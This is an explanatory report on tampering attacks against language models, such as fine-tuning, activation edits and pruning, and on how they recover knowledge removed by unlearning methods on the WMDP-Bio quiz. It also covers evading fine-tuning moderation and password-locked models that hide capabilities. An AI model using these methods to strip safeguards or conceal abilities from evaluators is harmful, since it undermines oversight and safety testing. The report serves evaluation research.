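# Model tampering attacks as a stricter test of what language models can do

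## What is a tampering attack, and why use one to test a model?

A tampering attack tries to draw unwanted behaviour out of a language model by changing the numbers the model stores, or the signals that pass through it as it runs, rather than by using a cleverly worded request. Researchers also use these attacks as tests. A developer may have trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to lose dangerous knowledge, and found no prompt that gets round the training. A little further training can then show how easily the safeguard can be undone. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed that evaluators add tampering to their usual search for harmful prompts, at a time when risk management and governance frameworks were coming to rely on evaluations.

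### Weights, activations and safeguards

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The procedure splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input, while the weights stay the same between conversations.

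Training sets the weights. Most of it happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller set of examples, and one fine-tuning step is one update of the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write its aim as finding the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

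−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here u is a user's message, s the standing instructions that precede it, a the answer the trainer wants, and p the probability that the changed model gives that answer. The sum runs over all the examples. The procedure makes the answers the trainer wants more likely, and it works the same way whether they are customer-service replies or instructions for a crime.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model, so many people use low-rank adaptation instead. In this method, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), the trainer freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For example, if a layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. The product is as large as the grid, but the trainer adjusts only 65,536 numbers, compared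 with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Savings of this size make tampering possible for people with modest hardware.

Developers also use fine-tuning to build in safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but does not try to remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge while leaving the rest intact.

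To check whether unlearning worked, researchers need a measure of hazardous knowledge that they can safely share. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied one, together with an unlearning method. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can learn to resist training. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%. Good unlearning lowers the score towards 25% while preserving scores on ordinary subjects. The paper's method tries to do this by disturbing the model's activations on hazardous text and preserving them on harmless text. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work, so a ten-point rise in the score does not directly measure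 added danger.

It also matters who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. A user who runs a private copy can also leave out the filters that screen a closed model's inputs and outputs. Open-weight models are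 not far behind closed ones. Estimates of the gap range from several months, in *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for tampering tests, to about a year, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Three kinds of attack

Attacks on a model differ in what the attacker changes.

| | Input-space attack | Latent-space attack | Weight-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The text the model receives | The activations, while the model runs | The weights, before the model runs |
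| Plain example | A tester introduces a biology quiz as an answer key that experts have checked, hoping for better answers | A tester adds a fixed pattern of numbers to one layer's activations whenever the model reads a quiz question | A tester trains an unlearned model for a few steps on biology text, then gives it the quiz in its plain form |
| Who can do it | Anyone who can send the model text | Anyone who runs a copy of the model | Anyone who runs a copy, and customers of some fine-tuning services |

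Latent-space and weight-space attacks count as tampering, but input-space attacks do not. All three are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show a capability it has. Weight-space attacks include pruning, in which the attacker deletes the weights that matter least to the model's output, and fine-tuning on harmless material such as encyclopedia articles. This kind of fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard even when nobody intends to attack it.

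Whether an attack counts as input-space or tampering depends on what the attacker changes, regardless of what the attacker can see. Some of the strongest prompt searches need a copy of the weights because they use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. These are still input-space attacks, since they produce text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Usage varies, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop abstract, counts malicious system prompts as "training-free tampering". This report classes them as input-space attacks.

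### From ten examples to a general method

Qi and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration in October 2023. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then tested the model on 330 new harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The share graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, five fine-tuning steps on ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%. Qi and colleagues concluded that this kind of safety training changes a model only superficially. Both models are now old, and the study tested refusal training, which had left the underlying knowledge in place, so it did not show whether unlearning would hold up better.

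Three months later, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors should be able to fine-tune the models they test. Outside auditors of leading models mostly had black-box access, which let them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access would let them inspect weights and activations and fine-tune the model, including to search for dormant harmful capabilities.

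Che, Casper and colleagues first presented the unlearning experiments at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, in *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*. They tested eight techniques for removing harmful capabilities against five input-space attacks and five "model-manipulation" attacks, and reported that 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods. The February 2025 preprint replaced "manipulation" with "tampering" and "unlearning" with "capabilities" in the title, added a sixth tampering attack and experiments on refusal training, and lowered the figure to 16 fine-tuning steps. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in July 2025.

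### Why prompts are not enough

Searching for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on how harmful a model's behaviour can be. Let h(x) be the harmfulness of the model's response to prompt x. The model's worst behaviour is the maximum of h over all possible prompts, but a test finds only the maximum over the prompts tried, which may be much lower.

The tester also cannot try every prompt. A current model may have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹⁰² different prompts of just 20 tokens. A machine that had tried a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10³⁶ of them. This does not show that testers miss much in practice, since most of those strings are gibberish and good search methods do not sample blindly. But it does mean that a test that finds no problems cannot prove there are none. Casper and colleagues had already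 made the same point about audits, where the number of possible inputs forces evaluators to rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter.

Tampering has a similar limit. Each fine-tuning run is only one of many possible attempts, so it too gives a lower bound, here on what a tampered model can do. No theorem guarantees that this bound is at least as high as the worst behavior a prompt could elicit. The closest result applies to attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. Every prompt corresponds to a set of embeddings, so a perfect, unrestricted search over embeddings would do at least as well as the best prompt of the same length, but real searches are neither perfect nor unrestricted. With fine-tuning, an attacker under no limits could train almost any answer into the model, so a similar guarantee would hold but would not be useful.

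Several kinds of attackers can tamper with a model. People who download an open-weight model can change its weights, and so can a thief who copies the weights of a closed one. Qi and colleagues added another group, customers who upload examples to a fine-tuning service without ever seeing the weights. The company can screen these examples, but screening can fail. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of a second set of ten examples, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 87.3%. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will accept no new jobs from the remaining ones after January 6, 2027.

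Che and colleagues also appeal to safety engineering, where designers check a structure against more than the load they expect. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the standard example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which the engineer calculates will withstand twice the greatest load it will meet in use. The reserve covers heavier traffic than expected, poorer materials, faulty theory, human error and possibly unforeseen kinds of failure. In a test of a model, tampering would serve as the extra load.

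### A direct conclusion and an indirect one

Two conclusions follow from these premises, and they need different evidence. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on the work, Casper (2025) called the question behind one conclusion "straightforward" and the question behind the other "indirect".

Tampering attacks support a direct conclusion about models that outsiders can change. For an open-weight model, a stolen model or one with a fine-tuning service, tampering is itself the threat, so a test without it omits a realistic attack. To support this conclusion, an evaluator need only carry out attacks within a real adversary's means and report the results. People may dispute the assumptions about the adversary's budget, skill and data, but the argument does not rely on analogy. A fine-tuning service allows fewer kinds of tampering than a downloadable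 model, since its customers cannot prune the model or access its activations.

The indirect conclusion is that a model's response to tampering can indicate that it is vulnerable to prompt attacks nobody has found yet. This applies to closed models, which nobody outside the company can alter. Casper went further and suggested that robustness to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a closed model. This reasoning requires a dependable relation between tampering and prompting, which the bridge analogy cannot establish.

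A model that survives a harsh attack, such as fine-tuning, will not necessarily survive a milder one, such as prompting. A bridge that holds 200 tonnes will hold 100 tonnes of the same kind of load, but this reasoning does not carry over freely from one kind of failure to another. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically guards against one particular mechanism, so a part may need one factor for permanent bending and another for fatigue. Fine-tuning and prompting look more like bending and fatigue than like two sizes of the same load. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* offers some evidence for this. In its tests of three open-weight models, safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning stayed brittle under attacks that take less effort, such as malicious system prompts combined with ready-made openings for the model's reply. The evidence is limited because the models were small, with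 1 to 9 billion weights, and a safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning may not in fact resist it.

A second difficulty is that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue. A report that tampering succeeded therefore carries little information. Reporting how much tampering it took, or how far the unwanted capability came back, could be more informative, but there is no agreed standard for either measure like the safety factor of 2 that engineers use for bridges.

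Toxicology is a closer parallel than bridge-building because it uses tests on one kind of thing to draw conclusions about another. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006), which Che and colleagues cite for the engineering principle, treats toxicology as the other main field that uses safety factors. A toxicologist finds the highest dose that does animals no observed harm and divides it, commonly by 10 for the step from animals to people and by 10 again for people who are unusually sensitive, so a dose of 50 milligrams becomes 0.5. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) sets out the assumptions behind this method, including a "monotonicity assumption" that a smaller dose is never more likely than a larger one to cause the response. It adds that better data on how animals and humans compare can raise a factor as well as lower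 it. If tampering is to stand in for unknown prompts as animals stand in for people, researchers need to put many models through both kinds of attack and hold back some of the prompt attacks to see whether tampering would have predicted their results.

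## Do tampering attacks find more than prompts do, and can they forecast unknown prompt attacks?

Che and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model Meta released in 2024. One version was the original. They made the other 64 by applying eight unlearning methods, each meant to remove dual-use biology knowledge, and saving eight evenly spaced checkpoints (copies of the weights) from each training run. They ran five input-space attacks and six tampering attacks on every version and recorded how much each raised the score on WMDP-Bio. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supplied one more prompt attack and kept it secret from most of the team.

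### Eight unlearning methods and a score for them

RMU (random misdirection for unlearning), which was introduced with the WMDP benchmark, disturbs the model's activations. Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) trains the model until hazardous topics produce activations at right angles to the original ones. RepNoise pushes hazardous activations towards random noise, and ELM teaches the model to write as if it did not know the subject.

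TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, trains the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. At each training step they run a short fine-tuning attack on the current weights, measure how much hazardous knowledge the attacked copy shows, and adjust the starting weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training minimises

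λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_general(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over many such attacks. L_safety is low when the attacked copy still lacks the unwanted knowledge. L_general is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The two λs set the balance between these aims. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, across 26 fine-tuning attacks, by default 500 steps long, a TAR model averaged 35.2% on the biology quiz, compared with 64.9% for an RMU model. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Their threat model covered only fine-tuning, not prompt attacks.

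A method that wrecked the model entirely would also bring the quiz score down to 25%. To rule out that kind of success, Che and colleagues compute an unlearning score that deducts any loss of general ability:

U = [(B₀ − B) − (G₀ − G)] / (B₀ − 0.25)

B is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, G is general ability, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. G combines MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice exams across many subjects, with MT-Bench, in which another language model grades replies in short conversations. The published scores are consistent with an average in which MT-Bench counts for half. A score of 1 means that the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio has fallen to the level of guessing, with no loss of general ability.

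Representation rerouting lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 0.44, from 0.70 to 0.26, and general ability by 0.01. Dividing the difference, 0.43, by 0.45 gives a score of about 0.96, the best of the eight methods. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by nearly as much, 0.42, but it also lowered general ability by 0.38, so its score is 0.04 divided by 0.45, or about 0.09.

### What the attacks recovered

Two of the five input-space attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use the model's gradients to search for effective strings of tokens. BEAST builds its strings from likely continuations, and a modified version of PAIR has a second language model propose a string and revise it based on the results. The fifth is the handwritten introduction that presents the quiz as a checked answer key. Each attack is meant to work across the whole quiz, so a prompt tailored to one question might do better.

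The tampering attacks altered the model's embeddings, altered its activations at one layer, pruned its weights, or fine-tuned it. There were three kinds of fine-tuning: LoRA on harmless encyclopedia text, LoRA on biology text, and training all the weights on biology text.

The table gives the results that Che and colleagues published with the models, for the best checkpoint from each method. The first three numeric columns show accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The lowest possible MT-Bench score is 0.1.

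| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
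| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

An evaluator who had only the five prompt attacks would have judged representation rerouting a success. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by two points, from 0.26 to 0.28, recovering about 5% of what unlearning had removed. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, recovering about 90%. Tampering recovered more than 30 points for every unlearning method that left the model usable.

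Tampering also took less computation. By the team's count, a GCG search needed at least 5,120 forward passes (runs of the model on a piece of text) and a fine-tuning attack no more than 16, although the counts are only roughly comparable because the texts differed in length. In the most striking case, a single fine-tuning step on all the weights, using non-hazardous biology text, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the speed of recovery does not by itself show what unlearning removed, so it remains a separate question whether the knowledge had been in the model all along.

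The paper is inconsistent about how much fine-tuning the attacks involved. According to the main text, every run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists one run of 25 steps and three of 50, each with 400 examples. This doesn't affect the one-step result, but the highest figures in the tampering column may come from the longer runs, so it is safer to read them as the effect of up to 50 steps.

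TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks best. According to the main text, only one of nine raised its score by more than 10 points, although the largest rise in the published table is 8. But its MT-Bench score of 0.12 is barely above the minimum, and Che and colleagues note that the TAR models often struggled with basic fluency. Such a model is of little use to an attacker or anyone else. Some of the damage may come from how Che and colleagues trained their copies, because Tamirisa and colleagues reported that a TAR model trained to refuse harmful requests scored 6.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, down from 8.1. Both teams found that TAR reduced multiple-choice knowledge, leaving the model at about 54% on MMLU.

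Quiz scores are somewhat uncertain because accuracy depends on how the tester reads the answers. The tester can take whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, or let the model write a reply and check that. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy after fine-tuning when testers compared letter probabilities, but that the result depended heavily on the scoring method. With a strong GCG prompt, accuracy on written replies was only 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A high score after an attack may therefore overstate how much biology the model could explain.

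### Ranking models and capping their risk

Tampering attacks help someone evaluate a closed model only if their results can be used either to rank models by their vulnerability to prompt attacks or to predict a score that no prompt attack will exceed.

Che and colleagues first examined how much the eleven attacks overlap. They put the results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They then applied principal component analysis, which summarizes many correlated measurements with a few combined scales. Three scales explained 89% of the variation, which the team takes as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

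Much of that overlap is among the prompt attacks, whose results correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Five sets of results this similar would reduce the number of scales needed even if tampering were unrelated to prompting. The tampering results correlated more weakly, both with each other and with the prompt results. The team attributes this to different mechanisms in the appendix, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation in the main text. If the mechanisms do differ, tampering would be a useful addition to prompt tests but a less dependable substitute for them.

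Fine-tuning worked well as an upper bound on the prompt attacks. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The exception appears to be the original model, where prompts reached 0.75 and tampering only 0.71. Nothing had suppressed its knowledge of biology, so fine-tuning had little to restore. The comparison may favour fine-tuning, because the team by default reports an average over several runs for the two gradient-guided searches, and that average can be lower than the best run's score.

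The UK AISI attack was a fairer test because the researchers who built the rest of the comparison could not have tuned it to that attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models, so an evaluator who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper limit on the attack's success would have been wrong about the other five.

Tampering scores are also a loose upper bound on what prompts can recover. Excluding TAR, the best checkpoints scored between 0.57 and 0.71 after tampering, but only between 0.27 and 0.39 under the best prompts. Tampering scores don't correctly rank the models by their vulnerability to prompts either. RMU scored lower than representation rerouting after tampering (0.57 against 0.66) but higher under prompts (0.34 against 0.28).

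The milder kinds of tampering worked better for ranking. Changes to embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved most like gradient-free prompt attacks, and they still correlated with the UK AISI attack, though the correlations were weaker overall. An evaluator would therefore need one set of tampering attacks for a ranking and another for a cap.

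Tampering results might also improve a forecast that already uses prompt results. To test this, the team fitted linear regressions that predicted the success of the strongest prompt attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method it had not been fitted on, and in the main comparison they also held out one prompt attack at a time. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from r = 0.77 to r = 0.83. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of prompt attacks' average success, which other prompt attacks predicted best.

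The gain from 0.77 to 0.83 is modest, and part of it may come from how the team chose the predictors. They compared the best combination of prompt attacks with the best combination of any attacks. With one prompt attack held out, there are 5 ways to pick four predictors from the remaining prompt attacks, and 330 ways to pick four from all eleven remaining attacks. The larger set of combinations includes the smaller one, so its best result cannot be worse, and it has many more combinations that could do well by luck.

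Che and colleagues think the test understates what tampering adds. The two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlate at 0.88, so either one is an unusually good guide to the other. A truly new attack might resemble the known ones much less, and tampering might then add more. This is plausible, but the correlations with tampering were weaker for the UK AISI attack, which was the closest the study came to a new one.

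The 65 models also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The eight checkpoints from each training run have much in common, and all eight runs started from the same model, which is small by current standards. Che and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat their p-values as formal tests. *TamperBench* found at least one highly effective tampering attack against each of 21 open-weight models, so vulnerability to tampering is not peculiar to this one. But the 65 versions of Llama cannot show whether tampering forecasts prompt attacks equally well on other models.

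The forecasts also did not carry over well to other questions. Scores on UK AISI's own test of dual-use biology correlated with WMDP-Bio scores (r = 0.64). After the team controlled for that correlation, the results of tampering on WMDP-Bio did little to predict how a model would do on the UK AISI test. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again the exceptions. This is a serious limit for evaluators, who are concerned with dangerous biology in general.

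### Models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measuring how often each complied with harmful requests. The models included the original, versions hardened with representation rerouting and TAR, and an "uncensored" version trained to comply with any request. Fine-tuning produced more compliance than the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which again had no safeguard to remove. The team found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to show whether one exists.

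They also tried Cascade, a proprietary attack from the red-teaming company Haize Labs. Cascade works over several turns of conversation, whereas the other attacks make each request in a single message. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success, although this evidence comes from the same nine models. Fine-tuning's success did not generally exceed Cascade's, so it failed as an upper limit on the success of prompt attacks. That limit had looked safer against the five standard prompt attacks, which were weaker than Cascade.

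### A safety case for closed models

In his April 2025 talk, Casper based his proposal for closed models on two observations. The first is that even the most resistant models withstand fine-tuning on at most a few dozen examples. The second is that fine-tuning brings out a model's harmful capabilities, even those hidden behind an unknown trigger, at least as well as any other method. If both hold, a model that resists fine-tuning on a few examples has passed a test that almost all models fail, and prompts should work no better against it than fine-tuning did.

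The argument depends mainly on the claim that no other method does better than fine-tuning. The result on 64 of 65 models supports this claim, and Casper cited it for that purpose. Cascade and the five exceptions to the UK AISI comparison count against it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models hardened against fine-tuning can still fall to simpler attacks, so passing a tampering test does not limit what other attacks can achieve.

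Another problem is that nearly all the evidence comes from models that fine-tuning breaks easily, where it naturally outperforms prompts. The safety case would assume that fine-tuning also outperforms prompts on a model it does not break. In the unlearning experiment, only TAR came close to producing such models. Prompts did even less to them than fine-tuning did, but the models were barely fluent. To rely on this assumption, a developer would need to see it hold for several models that are both useful and hard to fine-tune.

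Failing the test would mean little for a closed model that offers no fine-tuning service. Representation rerouting fails badly, yet the five prompt attacks recovered almost nothing from it. Under Casper's proposal, the developer of a closed model that failed would have to go without this kind of safety case or find other evidence that prompts cannot recover the capabilities that fine-tuning can. Passing would be more informative, provided the developer had also tested the model with strong prompt attacks, including multi-turn ones.

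## Does fine-tuning reveal a capability the model already had, or teach it a new one?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new things, so it is an imperfect test of what the model already knew. If an evaluator trains a model that has undergone unlearning on biology text and its quiz score rises, the model may have regained knowledge that unlearning left in the weights, or it may have learned some biology from the text. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that experiments that undo safety training often cannot show which of these happened.

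Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches it may not matter much for an open-weight model, since an attacker gets the capability either way. It matters more when a developer claims that unlearning removed hazardous knowledge. It also matters for closed models, because tampering can reveal a risk from undiscovered prompts only if the capability is already in the weights. A prompt can't draw out knowledge that fine-tuning had to add, unless the prompt supplies that knowledge itself.

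Knowledge is hidden if the weights still hold it but the model does not ordinarily show it, removed if the weights no longer hold it, and never learned if they never did. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between hidden and removed knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary, because that would provide the capability. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar criterion, counting knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even when light fine-tuning can. It therefore classes RMU as erasure and circuit breaking as concealment. Yet in tests by Che and colleagues, the best prompts recovered more knowledge from models treated with RMU than from those treated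 with circuit breaking, so the classification depends on which prompts the tester tries.

### Too little training to teach much?

Some successful attacks involve too little training to teach a model much, so they probably reveal knowledge it already had. A single fine-tuning step on 64 short passages of non-hazardous biology raised most unlearned models' scores on WMDP-Bio by more than 25 percentage points. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so that rise means roughly 300 more correct answers, and the 64 passages are unlikely to have contained them.

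A higher score on a multiple-choice test does not always mean that a model knows more biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. If fine-tuning restored only a model's skill at multiple-choice tests, its score could rise about 20 points above guessing without it recovering any knowledge of biology. That strategy alone cannot account for the scores of 57% to 71% that most unlearned models reached under the strongest tampering.

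Recovery of forgotten answers is more convincing evidence that the model still had them when the training text could not have contained them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning brought back forgotten answers when the text was in the same format but about different people or things, so it could not have taught the missing facts. Text about the same people or things in a different format did not bring the answers back. This result conflicts with an earlier benchmark, BLUR, in which similarity of topic mattered most.

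*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined the weights of networks small enough for researchers to read which concepts they encode. Erased concepts came back after fine-tuning on unrelated material, and the weights moved mostly in the opposite direction to the change that had erased them. We would expect this if fine-tuning uncovers old knowledge, though language models are far more complicated than these networks.

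### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a general test. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if

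I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose it had happened in 1949 instead, and the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Someone with unlimited skill at reading weights could then only guess between the years. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge, since even a vague idea of what the organisation is rules out a founding a million years ago.

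Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. They choose facts that give no clues to one another and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. They split the facts at random into five parts and fine-tune the unlearned model on four.
3. They test the model on the fifth part, which the fine-tuning never touched.

If the weights no longer hold the facts in the fifth part, training on the other four should not help the model recall them. But if unlearning only taught the model not to state facts of this kind, training on some of them can undo that for all of them.

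They tested this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions in largely unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each part had 157 questions. On everything learned in pretraining, the attacked model was at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same fine-tuning.

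That figure slightly overstates the attack's success because guessing earns 25% on a four-choice quiz. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is roughly 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even with this correction, most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still there.

The test depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with invented birthdays for invented people. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on four of the list's five parts. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, so training on some birthdays had taught it almost nothing about the others. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) also supports this reasoning. In that study, the model rarely started getting facts right if they were left out of the fine-tuning data, unless it had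 shown traces of knowing them beforehand.

The test can also come out negative. Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The attack still recovered much of the knowledge after unlearning with RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. Studies that teach a model facts and then unlearn them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

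In a further experiment, researchers taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers, so that the knowledge stayed in place, and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

A positive result from this test is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a negative one does not prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not expose the rest. The test also does not suit skills such as programming, because practice on one problem helps with the next. It is therefore less useful for hazards that depend more on know-how than on separate facts.

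Comparing outputs can't replace fine-tuning as a test of unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents an unlearning method that brings a model's outputs close to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data, but fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened its effect.

### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid capabilities in models, so they knew the capabilities were there before fine-tuning. They trained the models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion weights copied the poor answers of one with 1 billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them without the password. Hofstätter and colleagues also used password-locked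 models to study elicitation techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. One example is too little to teach programming, so the fine-tuning must have exposed an ability that was already there. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

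Fine-tuning was less effective when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. Performance then often stayed far below the level reached with the password, no matter how many demonstrations were used. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little to reward. An evaluator who had only these methods could have missed an ability that the model showed when given the password.

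How a capability was hidden also affected how much training it took to recover. In a toy task, small models that had learned the password rule from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had first learned the task without a password. Real hidden capabilities may be even harder to recover. A password is a simple trigger, and the locking trained the models to do the task well whenever the password appeared, which may have made the ability unusually easy to unlock.

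### Models that never saw the text

O'Brien and colleagues kept hazardous text out of pretraining. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from dual-use biology papers, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

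The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Encyclopedia text is a poor source of specialist virology, so the contrast suggests that circuit breaking hid knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

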